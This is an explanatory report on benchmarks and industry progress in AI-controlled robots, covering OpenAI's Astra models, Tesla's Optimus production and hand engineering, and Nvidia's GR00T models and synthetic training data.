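Robocurve, described on its Y Combinator launch page as a startup that evaluates AI models and robots, connected Astra to two physical robot arms and asked it to put a red block into a bowl. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, against 8 of 20 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20 attempts. In many of the failures, it found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it close to the slot, but couldn't complete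 the last few millimeters.

With 20 attempts at each task, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 75 to nearly 100 percent for the block and from about 1 to 32 percent for the puzzle piece. Those ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of its attempts, while the best of the 40 specialized robot models on the public leaderboard averaged 19.3 percent. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in under 1 percent with the same supporting software, so that software alone can't explain Astra's result.

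Individual tasks show a sharp split.

| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solving an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stacking blocks from a verbal instruction | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Inserting tubes | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra did well on tasks with hard-to-understand instructions and easy movements, while specialized models did well on tasks with easy instructions and difficult movements. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could identify the right tile but never completed the task, while the best specialized model completed it 90 percent of the time. Astra also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages that the specialized models didn't get. Most of the researchers work at universities, but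 some belong to the RoboDojo team, which benefits from attention to its benchmark.

In one experiment, researchers tested whether Astra corrects itself by interfering with its cameras or movements in eight object layouts it could already handle. With every picture upside down, Astra still picked up the object in all eight. When software shifted each movement in a random direction by an average of 10 centimeters, Astra succeeded in three. That suggests some ability to notice an error and compensate, though repeated attempts may also have helped. Showing Astra an example of the task lowered its success rate from 22.9 percent to 17.9 percent with pictures of a demonstration and to 12.9 percent with a text description.

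The researchers also tested Astra on real robot arms, but stopped before completing the benchmark's official tests because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt. A movement that only fails a trial in simulation could break the robot or the part in a factory, or injure someone nearby.

Another comparison came from Toloka, which sells datasets. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tried several ways of using Astra on a real two-armed robot, with 20 fixed scenes per test. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder one, it had to put a named object, out of three, into the correct one of two containers.

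When Astra wrote a conventional control program, the robot succeeded in 60 percent of the easier scenes and 30 percent of the harder ones. One engineer could produce such a program in a couple of evenings, where a team once needed months, but it failed on almost every unusual shape, such as a clamp, because the code has to anticipate each case. When Astra picked from a menu of ready-made movements, the robot succeeded in only 25 percent of the easier scenes. When Astra looked at the pictures and controlled the gripper itself, the robot succeeded in 90 percent of the harder scenes, at about $5 per attempt. The result is somewhat more credible because Toloka has little to gain from a finding that robots may need less training data, but the test was narrow, with only twenty scenes of moving objects into containers.

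### Results for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, tested both models on Ember-0, its benchmark of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot. It repeated each task 30 times and ran six identical stations in parallel, so it could complete all 480 trials in a day. iFeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the average success rate as 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Chance would typically shift an average over 480 trials by only a few points, so it can't account for the 21.6-point gain.

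The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10 to 90 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at these tasks in all 143 valid attempts. Cloth and rope are difficult because their shape changes with every touch, and the robot had no sense of touch. XDOF expects models to reach the top score on its benchmark soon. It has an interest in drawing attention to the benchmark, and OpenAI's developer account shared the result.

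Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested control of a whole robot body rather than just an arm, though only in simulation. The company, which benchmarks AI models, gave each model control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice runs, could save notes and code, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

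In the humanoid tests, every model walked the robot to its goal every time in the navigation task, and GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten scenes. Its predecessor had failed at this kind of precise fit, but the test was simulated, and a simulator can leave out much of what makes real parts jam. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

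Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into a single rating. Playground offers to evaluate robot models for their developers, so it benefits from interest in such ratings. By its measure, the best model's odds of outscoring a fixed reference model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Most of the recent gain came from two releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the top rating by 281 points within eight days, about a fivefold increase in the odds. Because the faster trend depends so heavily on two models, it may not last.

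General-purpose models usually control robots about as well as their coding skill would predict, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates far above that level. Playground believes that developers have begun to train these models specifically for robots, though it says that public results are not yet enough to identify the cause. If Playground is right, data from OpenAI's robot stations may already be useful to the company's main models, and the general-purpose approach needs more robot data than the first Astra tests suggested.

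### The speed problem

A factory robot also has to keep up with the line. Nvidia, which sells chips for AI and robots, measured an average of 18.56 seconds for each decision by GPT-6 Astra when it controlled a robot directly, according to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). The same article gives 37 seconds as the cycle time for a loading step at BMW. Suppose the step takes ten decisions, to find the part, reach for it, adjust, grip, lift and so on. The waiting alone comes to

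$$10 \times 18.56 = 185.6 \text{ seconds},$$

about five times what the line allows, before the arm has moved at all. To keep up, the robot would have to make each decision and carry it out in 3.7 seconds.

Walking is much harder because a legged robot has to correct its balance many times a second. In a test by the robot company Galbot, a 30-second simulated walk took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total (Galbot Team, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 2026). The simulation paused during each call, which a real robot could not do in the middle of a step.

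Slower attempts cost more because users pay for the text the model generates while it reasons. In a joint report by the Chinese AI company SenseTime and several partners, Astra took more than four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder. Toloka's attempts were far cheaper at $5 each, but at that price a workstation repeating a 37-second step about 97 times an hour would cost roughly $490 an hour.

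The time and cost per completed task fall quickly as a model fails less often. On the real-robot part of RoboDojo, the best general-purpose model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task, according to Playground. Most of that time and money went to failed attempts, since one success in ten implies about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Playground projects that if the pace of improvement since September holds for a year, the best model will complete nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter.

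### Three ways around it

Developers could make the models faster. The average wait on Ember-0 fell from 15 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so ten decisions would now take 101 seconds, less than three times the BMW limit. If the wait kept falling by a third about every two months, it would reach 3.7 seconds in about five months, but two data points are a weak basis for a forecast. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, says Astra reasons for about as long over easy movements as hard ones, so some of the delay may be unnecessary.

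A small model on the robot could also handle the fast movements while the large one supervises. Galbot combined Astra with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the startup Physical Intelligence, and scored 48 percent on a subset of RoboDojo. Over 50 trials, the combination used about 45 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that determine the price) than Astra alone.

Success rates depend heavily on how the two models divide the work. In the SenseTime report, a system in which Astra only set goals for a smaller model succeeded 5.83 percent of the time. When the smaller model proposed four possible movements and Astra reviewed them before the robot acted, the rate rose to 25.83 percent, with no new robot data. Review by Astra is expensive, at $17.72 per attempt in Nvidia's tests. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra won't take over everything in robotics,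 because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small model for when the connection drops. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks it is "totally possible" for one large model to handle both the reasoning and the movement.

The large model can also do its work before the robot starts. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program that plays a piano in simulation with two robot hands, and Astra improved it over repeated trials. The program doesn't have to wait for Astra while it runs, so it can send new joint commands every 0.05 seconds. Zhu Wentao of the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo described another case, in which a student gave Astra a single instruction and it worked in a simulator for a day and a half until it had trained a controller that spins a pen in a robot hand. OpenAI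 needed a research team to train Dactyl in simulation, though Dactyl also worked on a real hand.

Researchers also use Astra to prepare training data. It can build a simulation of a laboratory from a few photographs, and the robotics company 深朴智能 found that it labeled robot recordings better than people did, at about the same cost. Nvidia put the cost of labeling an hour of robot video at about $88.50 with Astra's highest reasoning setting. Williams expects these uses to speed up robotics whether or not models like Astra ever control robots on the job.

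### Anthropic's experiments without a robot of its own

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no robot program comparable to OpenAI's, but it has studied how much its models help people use robots. In Project Fetch, published in November 2025, two teams of Anthropic staff without robotics experience programmed a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed more of the tasks, in about half the time. Claude wrote code and explained the equipment, while people connected the hardware and ran the robot.

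Anthropic published a sequel, *Project Fetch: Phase Two*, in June 2026, and a broader study, *Claude Plays Robotics*, in July. The July study included 40 tasks for a robot arm. Newer models got further through the steps but completed the whole task at most 5.5 percent of the time, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the company's models, found that performance depended heavily on how a model was connected to a robot. Models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a smaller trained controller or had simple tools for working out the robot's orientation. Testing a model alone can therefore underestimate what it could do with better equipment. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, finished second to GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated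 humanoid, so a developer doesn't need a robot program to produce one of the best models for controlling robots.

### OpenAI and the five questions

These tests mostly involve small jobs with blocks, dishes, clothes and toys. The conveyor task comes closest to industrial work, but it took place in a simulator. OpenAI has no equivalent of Google's trial at Mercedes-Benz, and nobody has shown GPT-6.2 Astra repairing a server or replacing a cable.

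The general-purpose approach removes the work of recording demonstrations. Google DeepMind's operators spent 12 months recording them for Gemini Robotics, while the testers of GPT-6 Astra could give it a new task in a sentence or two. People still set up the cameras, put the objects back after each trial and stop the robot when it does something dangerous. No tester has published an intervention rate for factory work. On Ember-0 the best model still fails nearly six times in ten, so for now every robot would need an attendant.

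OpenAI hasn't shown its humanoid in public, so presumably none are doing paid work. Other companies make the robot arms used in the tests, and people repair them. OpenAI was hiring field engineers to fix mechanical, electrical and software faults in its data-collection stations. Its plans for mass production include contract manufacturers, so even a successful humanoid would at first depend on other companies' factory workers.

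OpenAI doesn't need to build its own humanoid for its models to control robots. A customer with a cheap robot arm and access to GPT-6.2 Astra can try it today, so OpenAI's models could spread to many machines even if its hardware program fails. As long as the model is too large to run on a robot, these machines need a connection to a data center, and OpenAI could stop them by cutting off access. Google DeepMind's on-device models can keep working without a connection, and so could a small controller trained with the help of a larger model.

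## Tesla's Optimus robot

Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk, has a factory line for humanoid robots but doesn't yet have the AI to make them widely useful. OpenAI, by contrast, has models that can control other companies' robots but hasn't shown a robot of its own.

Musk announced Optimus in 2021 with a dancer in a robot costume, and Tesla showed a walking prototype the following year. The robot weighs about 70 kilograms and has five-fingered hands. Tesla wants to use it first for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock, and later in homes. Musk told shareholders on December 3, 2026 that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics, 2026) notes that the robot currently brings in no revenue.

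### Musk's targets and what happened

Musk has been setting target dates for Optimus for years. According to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026), he predicted 5,000 robots for 2025 and probably missed that number. In October 2025, he planned to unveil the third version in early 2026 and to have a production line for a million robots by the end of that year, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He first gave a date for sales to other companies in a July 2024 post on X.

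| Target | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 robots built | 2025 | Tesla published no count and probably fell short |
| Third version unveiled | February or March 2026 | Musk still called it "almost ready to demonstrate" on the first-quarter earnings call |
| Production starts | Before the end of 2026 | Early production began in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Line for a million robots a year | End of 2026 | Tesla had installed most of it by October 2026, but full output is at least a year away |
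| High-volume production for other companies | 2026 | Musk now expects the first deliveries around the end of 2027 |

Tesla started production on time but missed the targets that required a finished robot or large numbers of robots. Since 2024, it has also pushed back the date for outside customers by at least a year. Given that record, the end of 2027 is better treated as the earliest likely date for outside customers than as the expected one.

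### Early production in Fremont

Tesla builds Optimus in Fremont, California, where it made the Model S and Model X until May 2026. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), filed in July, listed the Optimus lines as under construction. On October 21, Tesla announced that production had begun.

*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk told investors Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line designed to make a million robots a year. He expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week, because parts of the design are still changing.

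Tesla hasn't said how many Optimus robots it currently makes. *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company's October update includes neither a production rate nor an annual capacity. The best available figures are second-hand, from *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which summarizes a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to that report, Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers reportedly want more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

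If "several hundred" means 400 a week, the line was running at 2 percent of its design capacity of 20,000 a week. To reach that capacity a year later, output would have to double about every nine weeks. Tesla's output recently grew faster than that, but from a very small base, and Musk expects a long initial period of slow growth.

Most Optimus robots stay at Tesla, which uses them for testing, training and data collection. Some work in its factories, but only in controlled areas, under supervision and on tasks that engineers have programmed individually.

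Tesla describes the robots from the Fremont line as its first of production quality and considers the process good enough for a commercial product. The Information reports that the version Tesla plans to sell still has to pass stricter durability and reliability tests. Both accounts could be right if "production quality" refers to how well the factory assembles the robots rather than how long they last.

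At the December shareholder meeting, Musk repeated that Tesla would make a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and start delivering it to outside customers at about the end of that year. Tesla is also building a second, much larger Optimus factory in Austin, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla's long-term goal for the factory is ten million robots a year, nearly 500 times the rate of 400 a week.

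Tesla's car business pays for most of the work on Optimus. According to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), Tesla's research and development spending rose 69 percent from a year earlier to $2.76 billion in the third quarter, while its operating profit fell 56 percent to $718 million. Capital spending more than doubled to $4.73 billion. The spending totals also cover cars, chips and AI computing, and Tesla doesn't publish Optimus's share.

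### Why a robot hand is hard to build

On the October earnings call, Musk said the hands, the robot's durability and its AI all need more work before Tesla can sell Optimus. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that an Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware, and that Musk agreed it was the main issue.

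A hand has to fit many moving joints into a small space and still grip hard. People manage this partly because the strongest muscles that bend the fingers are in the forearm, and tendons carry their pull across the wrist. A robot designer can put the motors in the hand or in the forearm. Motors that fit inside a hand are weak, so they need gears that trade speed for force, and tiny gear teeth wear out under load. The forearm has room for bigger motors, but then the cables that move the fingers have to run through a wrist that bends, and they stretch and fray.

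A short calculation gives an idea of the loads. Suppose a fingertip 8 centimeters from the knuckle presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The turning force at the knuckle is

$$10 \times 0.08 = 0.8 \text{ newton-meters}.$$

If a cable turns that knuckle through a pulley with a radius of 1 centimeter, it must pull with $0.8 / 0.01 = 80$ newtons, eight times the force at the fingertip. A larger pulley would reduce the force on the cable but make the finger thicker, and the designer faces the same compromise at every powered joint.

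Another problem is the surface of the fingers, which Musk said must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear. Unlike human skin, it can't heal. Tesla also doubts the reliability of the custom gears it designed for the robot. The Information reported that the hands are fragile, which suggests that durability is already a problem on the production line.

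### Durability and AI

Musk wants to be sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. That is a demanding standard because Tesla hopes the robot will work around the clock. A hand that closes once every ten seconds closes about 260,000 times in a month, and every grip loads the same gears and cables.

Breakdowns are also more awkward for a walking robot than for a machine on wheels. On Tesla's July call (Tesla, 2026), Musk described a failed Optimus as a 70-kilogram robot that has "just flopped over", which people would have to carry away like a body. A factory that bought Optimus to save labor would need staff to move and repair failed robots.

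Musk wants Optimus to be able to do a task after someone asks for it or shows it a video, with no programming. In July he claimed that no humanoid could do generalized tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote controlled. That was too sweeping, because the same month Google DeepMind released a model that lets Apollo 2 follow ordinary instructions, though it often fails. Lambert disputes Musk's claim that no rival is close and thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng look at least as far along.

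On October 21 Musk promised to show, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed it to do. The video would be useful evidence of the robot's abilities only if Tesla also published how often the robot fails.

Optimus also needs a faster onboard computer. Tesla plans to install its AI5 chip, which has about ten times the computing power of the current AI4, around April 2027. Onboard computing could let Optimus keep working without a connection, as robots running Google DeepMind's on-device models can. Robots made before the switch to AI5 will presumably use AI4, so much of the first year's output may differ from the product Tesla eventually sells.

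### Ten thousand parts without a supply chain

When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, side mirrors, windshields and body panels from companies that had made them for decades. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk said on the July call. Tesla has had to either persuade suppliers to make new parts or make them itself. Musk expects Optimus to be the hardest product Tesla has tried to mass-produce, because he thinks the difficulty grows with the share of new parts, and everything on the robot is new.

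The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits output, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Quality has a similar problem. Suppose that each of 10,000 parts is sound 99.99 percent of the time and that defects are independent. The chance that a robot contains no bad part is

$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37,$$

so almost two in three robots would have at least one. Carmakers deal with this through years of testing and correction with the same suppliers. Tesla's suppliers for Optimus haven't had those years, and The Information reports that some can't maintain quality at volume and that parts don't line up on the assembly line.

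Someone at the December meeting noted that building a million robots would take many millions of precisely cut gears. According to Modern Robotics, Musk answered that the company was developing new production methods, and he didn't name a supplier. Tesla makes almost all of its production equipment for Optimus itself, which gives it more control over the schedule but also leaves it with more to invent. It also plans to make its own chips at a plant called Terafab, a joint project with SpaceX.

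### The Optimus Academy

Tesla trains its driving software on data from customers' cars. It has delivered more than ten million cars, and customers pay for them and for the electricity. A car can record what its cameras see and how the driver uses the steering wheel and pedals, the same controls the software has to learn to use. A person driving to work can therefore produce a usable training example without meaning to.

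No fleet of humanoids exists to collect training data the way Tesla's cars do, because customers won't buy a robot that can't yet do useful work. A video of a person folding a shirt doesn't record the motor commands Optimus would need to fold one. A humanoid is also harder to control than a car, because its software has to coordinate dozens of joints, while a car's software mainly sets the steering and speed.

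Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, said on the July call that Optimus has human proportions so that it can learn from people. Tesla can observe its own factory workers and use internet videos of people doing household and industrial tasks. A dedicated team also records a smaller set of high-quality demonstrations. Together, these data give the model a starting point.

Tesla's next step is the Optimus Academy, where it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in the real world as well as in simulation. It intends to use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, gets a signal for success or failure, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Practice gives Tesla data from the robot's own body, including the effects of small differences between its hand and a person's. The first robots from Fremont go to the Academy.

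If 10,000 robots each attempted one task a minute, they would need 13 minutes to match the number of demonstrations used to train Google's RT-2, about 130,000, which Google's operators took 17 months to collect. This comparison overstates the Academy's advantage, because each of Google's demonstrations was a deliberate example by a person, while most of the robots' early attempts would fail.

After each attempt at the Academy, someone or something has to put the objects back and judge whether the attempt succeeded. Musk says that the robots will train one another, but Tesla hasn't published how that would work. With one attendant for every ten robots, the Academy would need 1,000 to 2,000 people on each shift. If robots lasted a month, a fleet of 10,000 would lose about 330 every day. Building the fleet at 400 robots a week would take six months to a year.

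Musk told investors in October that a shortage of crowdsourced training data wasn't the main bottleneck, and that Tesla still had many problems to solve in designing the AI itself. If he is right, a larger Academy won't be enough to solve them.

### Rodney Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who cofounded the Roomba maker iRobot, doubts that videos of people at work will teach robots much about using their hands. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* criticized Tesla and the humanoid startup Figure for planning to train robots on such videos.

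Brooks first argues that video records where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip. People rely heavily on that information. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with especially many in the fingertips. Brooks describes an experiment from the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson's laboratory. A person lights a match, then tries again after an anesthetic has numbed the fingertips. The person can still see the match and move every finger, but fumbles and takes several times as long.

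Brooks then disputes the belief that enough data will solve the problem, as it did for speech, images and text. He argues that those successes also depended on good ways of capturing and preparing the data. Speech recognition, for instance, built on decades of telephone engineering that had worked out which parts of a sound matter to a listener. Engineers have no comparable standard for recording touch and no archive of touch data to match the text and pictures on the web, and more videos of hands would not supply the missing touch data.

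Tesla's engineers accept part of this criticism. Elluswamy said in October that a robot can't learn to handle objects only by watching people and has to practice. The Academy could supply some of the missing data, since a robot can record the forces in its joints while it works. However, Optimus can record only what its sensors detect, so Tesla would need to build a hand that is both sensitive and durable.

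Another reply is that robots may need less touch than people do. In 2018 OpenAI's Dactyl turned a block in its fingers using the positions of the fingertips and the block, without the hand's touch sensors. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope by controlling a robot with no sense of touch. These results count against the strongest reading of Brooks's title, but they don't show that a robot can do factory work without touch.

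The failures fit Brooks's argument better. Google DeepMind's model was far worse at screwing in a light bulb than at removing one, and GPT-6 Astra struggled to fit a puzzle piece into its slot. In both cases, the robot failed when it had to line up two parts that were touching. Better vision and more practice might also fix this, so the failures don't prove that touch is the cause.

Brooks expects that most machines sold as humanoids 15 years from now will have wheels, and that many will have simple grippers instead of fingers. He has a commercial interest in that outcome, because his company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. Timothy B. Lee similarly thinks simpler robots will do most of the work. If Brooks is right, Tesla's investment in human-like hands would look expensive and unnecessary.

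### Musk's other AI company

Tesla doesn't train a leading general-purpose model, but it owns shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which does. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, the AI developer Musk founded in 2023, and its Grok models.

The two companies already develop software together. In a project called Digital Optimus, a Grok model sets a series of tasks and a smaller Tesla model carries them out on a computer screen. The Tesla model watches the screen as live video and controls the computer much as Tesla's driving software controls a car. Musk says the physical Optimus robot will need this skill to use touch screens. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) reports that in early December Musk demonstrated "Groktimus" live, which combines Grok with Tesla's vision technology and plays a video game. Playing a game doesn't test hands or balance, so the demonstration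 reveals little about how well Optimus would work.

In October 2026 Tesla and SpaceX formed special committees to consider a merger. Companies use these committees when one person has an interest on both sides, as Musk does. Musk spoke in favor of combining the companies on SpaceX's earnings call, but told Tesla's investors on October 21 that they shouldn't assume it would happen. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board and leads its committee, told shareholders on December 3 that the talks were making progress but had produced no agreement, and that she couldn't guarantee one. CNBC's sources expect a deal by Christmas.

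A merger would put a frontier AI developer and a humanoid factory in one company. Tesla also refines lithium, makes batteries, and is preparing to make solar panels from raw silicon. On paper, the combined company would cover more of the physical supply chain behind AI than Google or OpenAI does, though people would still run almost all of it.

In October 2025, while seeking a larger stake in Tesla, Musk told investors that he wouldn't be comfortable building a "robot army" without strong influence over it. Mohseni's bargaining model applies here, with the company's owner in the AI's place. If Optimus ever did most physical work, Tesla's voting rules would matter to many people who own no Tesla shares.

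### Optimus and the five questions

Optimus still does only narrow, programmed tasks in parts of Tesla's factories, and the industrial work Tesla plans for customers won't start until around the end of 2027. Nothing so far suggests that it can repair a server or a power line.

People program the tasks for Tesla's Optimus robots, record demonstrations and supervise the robots at work. At a public event in October 2024, remote operators helped control the Optimus robots that served drinks and chatted with guests. Tesla doesn't publish how often people have to intervene, so outsiders can't tell whether the robots in its factories save any labor.

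If Tesla built several hundred robots a week from August to early December, it would make roughly 5,000 to 8,500. That would make it a large producer of humanoids, but far fewer of the robots do useful production work, since most are used for testing or collecting data.

Tesla workers, including some who moved from the Model S, Model X and Model Y lines, build Optimus with many parts from outside suppliers. People also have to repair the robots, and until the robots' hands last longer, each new robot adds to that work. Optimus could eventually help build more Optimus robots, but it would first have to become reliable at ordinary factory jobs.

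Tesla is connected to frontier AI through Musk and SpaceX. Grok could direct Optimus whether or not Tesla and SpaceX merge, although a merger would make it easier for them to share data, chips and staff. For now, Tesla can build more humanoids than it has useful work for, which is the opposite of the problem Google and OpenAI have.

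## Nvidia, other technology firms and the funding of humanoid startups

Tesla wants to make its own robots, chips and AI models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, supplies computers and software to many of the companies that sell humanoids, but doesn't sell one itself. It has also bought shares in several of these companies, often alongside Google, Amazon, SoftBank or Jeff Bezos.

### What Nvidia sells to robot makers

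A robot maker first needs chips in a data center to train the model that will control its robot. Nvidia used up to 1,024 of its H100 chips at once to train its robot model, GR00T N1. The training took about 50,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running all 1,024 chips for roughly two days.

The maker can then train and test a virtual robot in Isaac, Nvidia's simulation software, which calculates how the robot moves and what happens when it touches something. In January Nvidia (2026) added Isaac Lab-Arena, which evaluates robots in simulation, and OSMO, which spreads the computing work across many machines.

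Nvidia also sells Jetson Thor, a computer that runs the model inside the finished robot. The developer kit cost $3,499 when it went on sale in August 2025.

GR00T connects these products. It is an open model, so a robot maker can download it, train it further on recordings from its own robot and install it on a Jetson computer. Version N1.7 came with a commercial license. Nvidia's *Isaac GR00T N1.7* describes the license as removing a barrier for companies that had only tested the model in research.

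In June Nvidia (2026) announced a complete humanoid design for university laboratories. The body comes from the Chinese company Unitree and the five-fingered hands from Sharpa, while Nvidia supplies the Jetson Thor computer, the software and the GR00T model.

Nvidia sells to competing robot makers, so it can earn money whichever of them wins. In March, Nvidia (2026) listed the industrial robot makers ABB, Fanuc, Kuka and Yaskawa and the humanoid makers Agility, Agibot and Figure among the companies building on its technology.

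### How GR00T N1 produces a movement

GR00T N1 is a vision-language-action model with 2.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the 55 billion of the largest RT-2. According to Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025), the model has two parts, which Nvidia trained together. The larger part processes the camera image and the instruction, updating its representation of the scene ten times a second. The smaller part uses that representation and the robot's current position to generate movements.

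The smaller part doesn't write out movements one number at a time, as RT-2 did. It starts with random numbers for the next 16 movements and corrects all of them in four steps:

$$A^{\tau+1/4} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,V$$

Here $A$ is the batch of movements, $\tau$ rises from 0 (random) to 1 (finished), and $V$ is the network's estimate of the whole change needed to get from the random numbers to the right movement. Suppose one joint should turn to 10 degrees and its random starting value is 2. A perfect network would estimate the change as 8, and each step would add a quarter of that, giving 4, 6, 8 and 10.

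The four steps take 63.9 milliseconds on one of Nvidia's data center chips. A batch of 16 movements lasts 133 milliseconds at 120 movements a second, so the next batch can be ready before the current one ends, as with Gemini Robotics.

Robots have different numbers of joints, so GR00T N1 uses a small separate network for each type of body to convert the robot's positions and movements into a common format. The rest of the model is the same for a single arm and a humanoid.

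### Turning computing time into training data

Nvidia had only 88 hours of its own teleoperated recordings for training GR00T N1, so it added public robot data, including Open X-Embodiment, and videos of people cooking, assembling things and using tools. The videos don't contain motor commands, so Nvidia trained another network to compare two moments in a video and compress the difference into a short code. The same code can stand for "move the right arm left" in a video of a person or a robot, which lets GR00T N1 learn from both.

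It then created far more data in two ways. One starts with a few dozen demonstrations that people record by controlling a simulated robot:

1. Software cuts each demonstration into pieces, one for each object the robot handles.
2. It places the objects somewhere else and shifts each piece of movement to match.
3. It fills in the movement between the pieces and runs the whole sequence in the simulator.
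4. It keeps the sequence only if the robot completes the task.

This method produced 780,000 demonstrations in 11 hours. A person working without a break would have needed about nine months.

Nvidia also used AI-generated video. It trained video generators on its 88 hours of recordings, gave them a starting image from one of the recordings, and prompted them to show a new action, such as moving a can to a different container. A language model proposed feasible actions and filtered out videos that didn't match the prompt. Another network, trained on real robot data, then estimated the movements that would have produced each video. This produced 827 hours of extra data.

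Generating the video took about 105,000 chip-hours, or 127 for every hour of video. That was twice as many chip-hours as training the model took, though the video was made on a slower type of chip. If a chip cost $1 an hour to rent, an hour of video would cost $127, probably more than an operator's wage for the same hour. But nobody had to set up the scenes, and Nvidia could use thousands of chips at once instead of thousands of robots.

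Adding the videos when Nvidia adapted the model to new tasks helped somewhat. In a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, it raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points with 30 demonstrations per task, 8.8 with 100 and 6.8 with 300. Each rate comes from about 2,400 trials, too many for chance to explain the gains. On a real humanoid, the gain was 5.8 points across eight tasks, but that is only four or five extra successes in about 80 trials, which could be luck.

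On a real humanoid, GR00T N1 succeeded 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.4 percent for an older method that learned each task from scratch. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the rates fell to 42.6 and 10.2 percent. These comparisons don't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of GR00T N1's other training.

Adapting GR00T N1 also made it lose some abilities. After the extra training, it could no longer pick up an apple with its left hand and pass it to its right, because every new demonstration used only the right hand. Nvidia acknowledged that the model handled mainly short tasks at a table, and that generated videos sometimes broke the laws of physics.

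### GR00T 2 and predicting what happens next

In May Nvidia (2025) announced version N1.5 and GR00T-Dreams, a software template that lets robot makers generate their own motion data. Version N1.7 added reasoning about the separate steps of a task, to keep the robot from losing track during long jobs.

The newest version, GR00T 2, uses a different design. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), by Nvidia researchers, argues that vision-language-action models can follow new instructions but struggle with movements they haven't practiced, a limit that Google's researchers had already found in RT-2. Their model, DreamZero, starts from a video generator and jointly predicts what the cameras will show next and how the robot should move. It generalized more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models. That result is for the research model, and a product built on the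 same design may perform differently.

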